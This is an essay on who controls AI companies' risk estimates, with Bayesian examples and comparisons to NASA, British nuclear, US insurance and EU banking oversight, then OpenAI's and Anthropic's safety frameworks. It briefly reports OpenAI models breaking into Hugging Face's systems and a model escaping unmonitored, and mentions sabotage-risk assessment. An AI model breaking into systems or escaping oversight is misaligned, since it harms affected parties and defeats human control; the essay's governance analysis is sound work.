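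Engineers also have interests that can bias their estimates. Some would lose money or prestige if the company cancelled a release, and evaluators may gain staff and standing from alarming results. People will blame an evaluator for missing a danger but rarely for delaying a harmless model, which probably pushes risk estimates up. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but it would be odd to trust engineers just because they are engineers. Unlike a biased evaluator, who has to persuade colleagues, a biased chief executive can replace them.

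Breaking the risk into steps and giving them to different assessors can limit both kinds of bias, because no single assessor could then easily steer the total estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate people how much a model would help with each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon.

The chief executive also knows less than the team about how it reached its estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a careful procedure in which each expert first estimates every part of a risk model alone and gives written reasons. The group then discusses the points on which it disagrees most, the experts revise their estimates, and the organisers combine them. Someone who sees only the final estimate of, say, 5% can't tell which of the dozens of judgements behind it they disagree with.

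Some of those judgements may be poor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that one expert seems to have ignored the starting value and given a figure three times lower, while another gave identical answers for tasks of quite different difficulty. An executive would be right to object to either, but they would have to read the working papers to find the mistake, and it would then make sense to show it to the team. Even a technically gifted chief executive would have this problem, because they usually weren't there when the team chose its tests.

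### What it takes to move from 5% to 0.5%

The chief executive in the earlier example thinks the risk is 0.5% and the team thinks it is 5%. Instead of arguing about rank, they can ask what evidence would justify a move of that size. Probability theory gives an answer, which is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

Team's odds: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526

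Chief executive's odds: 0.005 / 0.995 ≈ 0.00503

Ratio: 0.0526 / 0.00503 ≈ 10.5

By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of harm by the probability of seeing that evidence if the harm will occur, divided by the probability of seeing it if the harm won't. To lower the estimate from 5% to 0.5%, the company needs evidence about 10.5 times as likely if the harm won't occur as if it will.

Suppose the evidence is a new safety test, which the model passes. Assume for simplicity that a harmless model always passes. The result then depends on how often the test would catch a model that would go on to cause severe harm:

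| Chance that the test catches a harmful model | Estimate after a pass, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 75% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 0.52% |
| 95% | 0.26% |

Passing a test that catches half of harmful models only lowers the estimate to 2.6%. The chief executive needs a test that catches a little over 90%. Getting below the company's 1% limit is easier. It takes a ratio of about 5.2, which means a test that catches about 81%. If harmless models sometimes fail too, a pass is weaker evidence. Several weaker tests can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't miss the same harmful models.

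Real evidence often shifts people's estimates by much less than the factor of 10.5 the chief executive wants. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the surprising result of an eight-week randomised trial, in which novices had done badly, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a factor of about 1.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that estimate also covered laboratory accidents and attacks without AI.

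Both sides can use this arithmetic. The chief executive can propose a test, and the team can say beforehand how often a dangerous model would pass it. The same standard applies to a team that wants to raise a 0.5% estimate to 5%. OpenAI has moved some way towards settling these matters by evidence. Since its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

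The probabilities used in this method are themselves estimates, so the two sides may just end up disagreeing about the quality of the test instead of the risk. Someone who orders ten tests and reports only the most favorable one can also produce an impressive ratio that means very little, so the calculation has to include all ten.

It also assumes the 5% was sound to begin with. If the team made a spreadsheet error, the right figure may be 0.5% even without new evidence about the model, and the team should correct its estimate. The case is harder when a chief executive accepts all the team's evidence but started out far less worried. That difference doesn't come from any test result, and the company still needs a rule about whose estimate goes to the board.

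Finally, many estimates are given in words, not numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of serious misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The evidence led the company to a rating it would have liked less, but nobody can check whether the increase was large enough, because the words don't correspond to any odds.

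### Estimates without an accident record

An executive might accept all this for aircraft but reject it for AI. US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and engineers can support such figures with long records of how parts fail. AI has hardly any record of severe accidents. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main argument against relying on risk estimates for frontier models. Analysts must rely on modelling and expert judgement, and they poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

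Testing the model more thoroughly isn't enough to estimate its risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that test results alone cannot express risk, and that there is little guidance on how to turn them into an estimate. A high score on a biology test may show that a model could help an attacker, but the risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how many would get caught, which the test doesn't measure.

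Even the question of what a model can do has become harder to answer. A model reaches Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. But in an update to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that the model had roughly reached the scores below which the threshold could be ruled out, so the company surveyed 16 employees, and remained uncertain afterwards. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, partly to avoid relying on such judgements. It put that risk at "very low but not negligible".

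METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised some of the evidence from that period. It reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, a case that also drew on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests. The rating was apparently right, but Anthropic hadn't shown that when it issued the rating.

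Research on expert disagreement supports the same conclusion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), and finds that the experts who know least about AI safety are the least worried. Whether to release a particular model is a much narrower question, but experts can disagree widely on narrower questions too. In the first round of forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, the middle half of the estimates for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

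The study by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that, if companies and governments carried on as usual, dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. After three rounds, they still disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no past cases to count.

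Experts sometimes disagree even when they assess the same thing. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three clinical experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses. They agreed least on the items with the highest stakes. They disagreed because they followed different clinical principles, so more careful rating probably wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

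Better evidence seems to reduce disagreement. After the forecasters in the outbreak study saw the trial's result and each other's answers, their estimates fell within a much narrower range.

### Do weak estimates deserve protection?

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits should inform decisions about frontier models but not settle them, at least until risk estimates improve. They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mostly on those thresholds, because tests of what a model can do give more certain results than estimates of its risk. An estimate above the limit might oblige the company to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to refuse permission. A company might also go ahead if it had good reasons to think the estimate was unreliable.

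Their advice still seems right about risk estimates, but its second half is out of date. It depended on capability tests staying comparatively clear, and Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 suggests that some have not.

A chief executive could use all this to argue that the team's estimate deserves no special protection. If other equally qualified people might have said 0.5%, a rule that protects the team's 5% gives authority to a number that depends on who happened to be hired, and it could hold back a useful model for no good reason. This is a strong argument against letting the estimate decide the matter automatically.

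Weak evidence is a poor argument for letting the chief executive replace the team's estimate. The chief executive's 0.5% has no accident record behind it either. If the evidence is too weak to support the team's figure, it is also too weak to show that the risk is below 1%, as the company's rule requires. Wider disagreement among experts also makes it easier to find one who supports the figure you want. A quarter of the forecasters in the outbreak study gave a figure at least 60 times lower than the median, so a tenfold reduction would not look unusual, though other engineers would notice it at once if the risk were well measured.

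Weak estimates therefore strengthen the case for protecting the team's work from replacement but weaken the case for making it binding. If the estimates carried no information at all, though, protecting them would only waste time. The outbreak forecasts narrowed, which suggests that expert estimates can at least respond to evidence, but nobody has a long enough record to say how accurate such estimates are on severe harms.

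The single figure is probably the least valuable thing the team produces. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had set out its reasoning, and it could have done little with the words "very low" alone. A board needs the range, the reasons and any disagreement within the team, particularly a disagreement of principle that an average would hide.

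## How do other industries protect the judgement of engineers and risk officers?

Spaceflight, nuclear power, insurance and banking each give someone other than the chief executive a formal say on risk. The table shows who that is in each industry and what happens when a leader disagrees with them.

| | Who judges the risk | Who appoints or removes them | If the leader disagrees | Who learns of it |
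|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authorities | Engineering, safety and medical specialists outside the project | NASA's administrator, through a chain of delegation | The project can't accept the risk without their agreement, and disputes go up the hierarchy | Higher managers, up to the administrator |
| British nuclear safety committee | At least seven members, one or more of them independent | The operator appoints; the regulator can veto | The operator may reject the advice | The regulator, with reasons |
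| US appointed actuary | One qualified actuary | The insurer's board | Management keeps its own figure and the actuary files a separate opinion | The board and the state regulator |
| EU bank's head of risk | A senior manager independent of the business lines | Removal needs the approval of the board in its supervisory role | The head of risk can go straight to the board | The board |

### NASA's second signature

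NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in February 2003, seventeen years after Challenger. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and they didn't obtain the pictures. The damaged wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

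The board that investigated the accident concluded that the shuttle programme had too much power over its own safety rules. Warwick's FlightGlobal article on the report quotes one board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended, in text published by Spaceflight Now, that NASA create an independent engineering authority. This body would write the technical standards and be the only one able to waive them. It would also run the hazard analysis, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

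Two of those powers would have mattered before Challenger, when the booster project waived its own launch constraint and didn't classify the damage to its seals as an anomaly. SpaceRef reports that the task group that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again felt the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

Under the governance rules that NASA (2023) adopted two decades later, separate technical authorities cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. NASA appoints and funds them independently of the projects they oversee. A manager can accept a safety risk only if the relevant technical authorities agree, on the technical merits, that it is acceptable. If people could get hurt, they or their official spokesperson must also agree to take the risk. The manager then formally accepts the risk and stays responsible for the outcome.

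Under this arrangement, engineers own the estimate, and the technical authorities also have a say in whether to take the risk. If they refuse, the project stops unless someone higher up settles the matter, so a manager can't override an unwelcome estimate just by announcing that they accept the risk. However, a very cautious technical authority can hold up a flight whose risk is well understood and arguably worth taking.

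Anyone at NASA, not only a technical authority, can also make a formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a presentation for its engineers, describes this as a disagreement important enough to need a timely review and decision by higher management. The dissenter first consults others and documents the disagreement, and can then raise it one level at a time, as far as the administrator. Nobody may suppress the dissent or retaliate against the dissenter.

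All technical authority at NASA originates with the administrator, who delegates it to others. A project manager can't dismiss the people who hold this authority or cut their funding, but the administrator could presumably take the role away from them. The administrator is NASA's equivalent of a chief executive, so these rules protect engineers much better from middle managers than from the person at the top.

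In May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator, the agency's third-ranking official, would also serve as chief engineer, and that its mission directorates would report directly to the administrator (NASA, 2026). It said the first change would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions." The associate administrator had previously overseen both the missions and the technical authorities, so the second change separates the two somewhat. But under the 2023 rules, the associate administrator also chairs the council that assesses the performance of NASA's programmes. If that is still true, the person who leads the engineering authority also has a stake in programmes meeting their targets, a combination the Columbia board wanted to avoid.

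### Starliner

On 5 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on its first crewed flight to the International Space Station. They expected to stay for a week or two. As the capsule approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew flew it by hand while four of the thrusters started working again, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in Starliner or make them wait for a SpaceX capsule.

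NASA later commissioned an independent team to investigate the flight. The team's 312-page report draws on 66 interviews, with people from senior management to line engineers, to describe how NASA and Boeing handled that decision. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces some of the harshest findings. Leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme and Boeing's operation kept signalling that they accepted the risk and were ready to bring the crew home in Starliner. The technical authorities, among others, felt that their input was "undervalued or ignored". Others in NASA's governance had to step in to make sure engineers analysed more data before the final decision. One person recalled colleagues asking why they should bother, since the man in charge was "driving in one direction".

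The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some interviewees felt NASA had to prove Boeing's capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate the data. The mission's managers published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return.

Formal dissent was of little use at that stage because there was not yet a decision to dissent from. In The Space Review's 2024 account, an official named DeLoach recalled a meeting where managers had only asked whether people had enough data to decide. DeLoach thought most of them wanted more work done. A leader can apply a lot of pressure before any decision is recorded, by making a preference obvious and letting doubters tire of arguing.

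In the end, NASA kept the astronauts on the station, and Starliner landed empty in September. A thruster in the crew module also failed on the way down, leaving a single working thruster for one axis of control. According to the investigators, a crew on board would have died if that one had failed too. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

People have judged the same process very differently. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised it highly. The panel, which Congress set up in 1968 to advise on NASA's safety, had followed the decision closely. It found that the technical authorities "had an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the return would be safe. It also praised senior leaders for staying closely involved, whereas Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator when the investigators' report came out, complained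 that they had not been involved enough. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, said in 2024 that the meetings were tense but not heated.

The investigators' account is probably more accurate about how the argument felt to the people who were losing it, since the investigators asked many more of them. The panel was better placed to judge the outcome, which was good. The technical authorities got the extra analysis, which is more than the engineers got on the night before Challenger. But saying no was unusually easy this time, because the capsule had already done everything in the test that required a crew aboard, and the astronauts could wait for a SpaceX capsule to bring them back. It's hard to know whether the technical authorities would have prevailed without that option.

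They have a worse record on the decisions before launch. Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight showed that its thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed test flights. The investigators found that NASA accepted the risk without resolving the heat problem, and so misjudged how serious the risk was. Despite its praise, the panel couldn't work out how NASA had come to waive a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module, where a thruster failed during the descent. NASA apparently lacked the data to justify the waiver.

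Extra signatures don't help much when everyone signs the same wrong estimate. One root cause was that NASA was buying a service and took what the investigators called a "hands-off approach" to the capsule's development, so it knew too little about the hardware. Another was the programme's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts. NASA has acknowledged that it let this goal influence engineering and operational decisions. The schedule can't have helped either, since the programme was officially within six months of a launch for 41 months of the five years before the flight.

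The panel's next annual report was more critical, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. It objected that NASA never declared a mishap or a serious close call during the flight, which left staff at NASA and Boeing unsure who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions. The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority, not the programme, to decide what counted as an anomaly. The panel now wants the rules to require a prompt declaration. In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, about twenty months after the thrusters failed.

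Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that Boeing and NASA were still working through the investigators' findings in June, and that the next Starliner flight, which will carry no crew, could be up to a year away. NASA also has fewer people to check the work. The panel expects NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, and NASA lists technical authority among the areas where the panel sees the agency's biggest challenges.

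### A nuclear committee whose advice the regulator sees

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Condition 13 of its standard licence requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee and to consult it on important safety matters. The committee only gives advice, and operators shouldn't ask it to approve their proposals, because ONR wants senior managers to remain responsible for the decisions.

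ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, last updated in March 2026, reproduces the condition in full. The condition's tenth paragraph requires an operator that intends to reject any of the committee's advice, "in whole or in part", to notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. This duty begins when the operator intends to reject the advice, so ONR may hear of a disagreement while there is still time to act. ONR can order a site to shut down an operation, so operators have an incentive to give convincing reasons.

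The operator must send ONR a full and accurate record of every committee meeting within 14 days, including any advice the committee gave. ONR also expects the operator to record its reasons for rejecting advice in the minutes of the board or whichever senior body made the decision, and to share them with the committee's chair. A chief executive who overrules the committee therefore leaves records in at least two places, including at ONR.

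The operator chooses the members, but it must appoint at least seven, including at least one who is independent of its operations. Five must attend each meeting, including an independent member. ONR counts members as independent only if they receive no benefit from the operator other than the fee for serving on the committee. That rules out employees, directors and the operator's consultants. Retired staff can qualify, but not as the only independent member. The operator must send ONR each new member's name, qualifications and experience, and nobody can stay on the committee if ONR objects to them.

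The condition lets ONR remove a member it considers unsuitable, but it doesn't require the operator to get ONR's consent before dropping a member who has become inconvenient. ONR would see the new member's name and could ask why the operator made the change, but that is a weaker safeguard than a rule against dismissal.

The definition of advice also leaves some room for argument. ONR uses the word only for points that, if ignored, could significantly harm nuclear safety or put the operator in breach of its licence. An operator can reject lesser points without notifying anyone. It might therefore be tempted to have a serious objection minuted as a lesser point, though this would be risky because ONR will soon read the minutes.

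The committee also comes into the process rather late. It considers the safety arguments that the operator's staff put before it, and ONR doesn't want it to carry out the detailed independent checks. If someone has already pressured the staff to lower an estimate, the committee may never see the original. ONR partly makes up for this by expecting the committee to consider staffing levels, outsourcing, the cumulative effect of reorganisations and the company's safety culture, as well as individual proposals. A chief executive who understaffs the safety team might therefore have to explain that to the committee too.

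Data on how often operators reject advice, and how ONR responds, would show whether the rule changes decisions or mostly produces paperwork. ONR warns its inspectors that an operator can comply with the condition and still have an ineffective committee.

### The insurer's two figures

An insurance company has to estimate how much it will pay on claims it has not yet settled and set that money aside as reserves. Some claims take decades to settle, so the estimate is uncertain. A lower estimate makes the company look more profitable today, so its managers face much the same temptation as an AI company's chief executive who wants a low estimate of a model's risk.

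US state regulators require a second opinion on insurers' reserves, the money set aside to pay claims. Through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, they write common instructions for the annual statements that insurers file. For property and casualty insurers, which cover risks such as car accidents and fires, the instructions require the board of directors to appoint a qualified actuary, who may be an employee or an outside consultant. Each year the actuary files an opinion on whether the reserves are reasonable, too low or too high, and also reports to the board.

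Management can disagree with the actuary and put a different figure in the accounts, but it can't present that figure as the actuary's.

Suppose an insurer's management sets aside $900 million in reserves, while the actuary's best estimate is $960 million and the actuary considers anything from $880 million to $1.05 billion reasonable. The actuary would file an opinion that the reserves are reasonable, and an outsider reading it wouldn't learn that the two disagreed. But the insurer must also give its regulator a confidential summary that shows the actuary's estimate beside its own. The regulator can see that management's figure is $60 million below the actuary's, and whether that happens every year.

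An insurer's board can replace the actuary, but the insurer must notify its home state's regulator within five business days. Within another ten business days, it must send the regulator a letter describing any disagreements with the former actuary over the previous 24 months about the content of the actuary's opinion, such as data quality or the risk that reserves would be inadequate. The letter must cover both resolved and unresolved disagreements, so a dispute is reported even if the actuary gave way under pressure. The insurer must also ask the former actuary to state in writing whether the letter is accurate, and send the reply to the regulator.

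Of the four arrangements, this one comes closest to solving the problem in the earlier example, where one estimate was 5% and the other 0.5%. The company can act before anyone settles who is right, and the person with authority over the figures can't suppress the other estimate.

The weakness of actuarial opinions is that an actuary may call a wide range of reserves reasonable. A management team that wants low reserves can aim for the bottom of the range every year and still get a clean opinion. The insurer also pays the actuary. In 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's, in *Insurance Actuaries: A Crisis of Credibility*, attacked the profession for approving reserves that turned out to be far too small. Actuaries replied, fairly enough, that nobody could have foreseen some of those claims. But insurers eventually find out what their claims cost, so regulators can compare an actuary's past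 estimates with what happened. They couldn't do that for estimates of a rare catastrophe.

### The bank's head of risk

The most familiar version of the role is a bank's chief risk officer, who oversees how the bank measures its risks, sets limits with the board, and challenges the people who lend and trade. Several banks ignored or sidelined their risk managers in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and lawmakers afterwards tried to give chief risk officers more protection.

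The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to have a risk function that is independent of the business, with enough authority, staff and access to the board. Under Article 76, a bank can't remove the head of that function without the prior approval of its "management body in its supervisory function". This means the supervisory board in countries where companies have two boards, and roughly the directors who oversee the executives elsewhere. The head of risk can also go to this body without asking the chief executive. For significant banks, the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on internal governance* (2021) add that the banking supervisor should promptly learn of a removal and the main reasons for it.

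The directive doesn't give the head of risk a veto, but the guidelines let a bank grant one over decisions made below board level, provided the bank defines the veto's scope and how to appeal it. In most disagreements with a chief executive, then, the head of risk's main power is to take the matter to the board, which helps only if the board is willing to listen. A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of risk can still leave them out of meetings or hint that their career has stalled.

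In the US, the Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. But this only works if someone holds the job. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve, 2023) found that when the bank's models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions. They assumed that customers would keep their deposits at the bank for longer, which reduced the measured risk but not the bank's actual exposure. Changing an assumption isn't always wrong, but the review found that this change was poorly supported.

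### Do banks with stronger risk officers take less risk?

Banking is the only one of the four industries in which researchers have been able to compare many companies, because banks are numerous, they publish a lot of data, and most of them went through the same crisis.

The best-known study is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They examined more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010, and built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk management. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. Pay is a useful measure because a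 company is less likely to pay a risk officer well if nobody listens to them, even if it gives them a senior title.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared this index with each bank's tail risk, measured as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index one year had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next. Banks that had scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share performance during it.

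*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how US banks performed in 2007 and 2008 depending on whom their chief risk officer reported to. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had smaller stock market losses and a higher return on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. This is some support for having risk officers report directly to the board, but it comes from one crisis, and a bank's share price is an indirect measure of how much risk it chose to take.

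Neither result shows that the risk officer caused the difference. A careful bank may appoint a strong risk officer and also make safer loans, and it might have made the same loans with a weak one. A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 cautious banks, of which 2% fail, and 100 bold banks, of which 10% fail, and that risk officers have no effect at all. If 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the bold ones have strong risk officers, the failure rates will be:

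Strong risk officer: (80 × 2% + 20 × 10%) / 100 = 3.6%

Weak risk officer: (20 × 2% + 80 × 10%) / 100 = 8.4%

In this example, a strong risk officer seems to cut failures by more than half but actually has no effect. The bias can also make risk officers look less effective than they are, if a troubled bank hires a powerful one because its supervisor insists.

Ellul and Yerramilli knew this, so they also compared each bank with itself over time. That removes the effect of any constant difference between banks, such as a long tradition of caution. It can't fully account for a change in a bank's attitude to risk, for example when a new chief executive strengthens the risk function and cuts back on dangerous loans in the same year.

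It is easier to tell whether risk officers reduce risk when a law forces banks to appoint them, because careful banks are then no longer the only ones to have them. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to rules requiring bank holding companies with over $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with over $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had them, and banks just above the size limits with banks just below. It found that neither the committee nor the risk officer reduced risk.

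Pagach and Warr (2010) reported similarly disappointing results in *The Effects of Enterprise Risk Management on Firm Performance*. They followed 106 companies, not all banks, that had announced the appointment of a chief risk officer, and found little change in most of the financial measures they checked.

These null results are the strongest evidence against expecting much from merely appointing a risk officer. They don't quite contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, whose index measured how much standing the risk officer had. A bank that appoints someone only because the law requires it can give them a small staff, modest pay and no influence, and would then score badly on that index. The new risk officers may also have prevented rare disasters that a few calm years of data wouldn't reveal, though anyone could make that excuse for a safety measure that shows no effect.

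Sending the risk officer's warnings to the board also assumes that the board will be more cautious than the chief executive. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that before the financial crisis, US banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk. Those directors presumably understood the risks and thought shareholders would gain from taking them. Even if a risk officer had a protected job and gave such a board an accurate estimate directly, the board could still accept the risk.

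## Who has the last word in AI companies' own rules?

AI companies mostly write their own rules, whereas banks, insurers and nuclear operators follow rules that someone else wrote. The companies' safety frameworks set out how they will assess severe risks and decide whether to develop or release a model. They also divide power between the people who appoint the risk assessors, the assessors themselves, and whoever can go ahead despite their advice. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision after staff have given their assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive also helps decide whether the assessment is good enough.

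### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Each danger has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

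OpenAI staff test each new frontier model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies. If it has crossed one, staff also write a report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards, or it can ask for more evidence.

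Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release the model. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one.

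On paper, this keeps the estimate separate from the decision, because nothing in Appendix B lets the chief executive rewrite the SAG's assessment. The filibuster rule is also reasonable, since without it the SAG, which has no veto, could block a release by never finishing its review. But the same rule allows a release on which the SAG has expressed no view, which would leave the board with no assessment to compare with the decision. A deadline for the review would have been safer. If the SAG missed it, leadership could go ahead but would have to record that it had no recommendation.

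The phrase "sufficiently minimize" covers both how much risk remains and how much is tolerable. As with Microsoft's rules, a leader who rejects the recommendation could therefore be overriding the estimate or accepting the risk, and the framework doesn't require them to say which.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to say whether the SAG agreed, so employees could learn of a disagreement that the public never hears about.

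The larger weakness is that leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, so a chief executive who finds one too cautious can wait for the term to end instead of dismissing them. The chair makes the final call when the group needs one, so choosing the chair may be enough to control the outcome. Leadership also controls the money and staff for the tests. A British nuclear operator chooses its safety committee too, but the regulator can object to members and is told about any advice the operator plans to reject.

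The chief executive can also change the thresholds. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI restricts one kind of change, which is lowering its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's, and it announces publicly that it has lowered them. The announcement would make it much harder to present the lower standard as ordinary compliance.

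The SAG needs people to run the tests it reviews, but the framework doesn't protect any particular team of testers. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The new version OpenAI has promised

OpenAI decided to revise the framework after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that most of the old text dates from December 2023. She also reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring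 the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. If so, a rule against overriding the estimate would not have helped, because the estimate itself was too low.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. At the end of September it was still "working on a framework to codify" its practices for safer training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the April 2025 rules, the SAG reviews every release the framework covers. The new wording may just be imprecise, or it may differ because the November post also covers early research, which the April rules hardly address. But if the next framework makes the SAG's review optional, the chief executive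 will gain power over the estimate.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and the more dangerous ones that it uses only internally. The report assesses each major threat and the overall level of risk and, if Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk, explains why.

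Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report on them. The company then collects criticism from other staff, particularly of weak methods and missing evidence, and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on any development or release plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

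The chief executive therefore judges the estimate as well as making the decision. If the experts' draft puts a risk at 5%, the chief executive and the RSO can find the analysis inadequate and send it back for more testing. That is reasonable if the report is weak, but they could also keep sending it back until the figure falls below 1%. Both would follow the procedure, because the policy has no rule that only the experts may change their own estimate.

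A decent argument for involving the chief executive is that a Risk Report is the company's public statement about its own products, and it would be strange to publish one that the chief executive thought was wrong. But the chief executive could address this by publishing their own view next to the experts' estimate, as an insurer's management can when it disagrees with its actuary.

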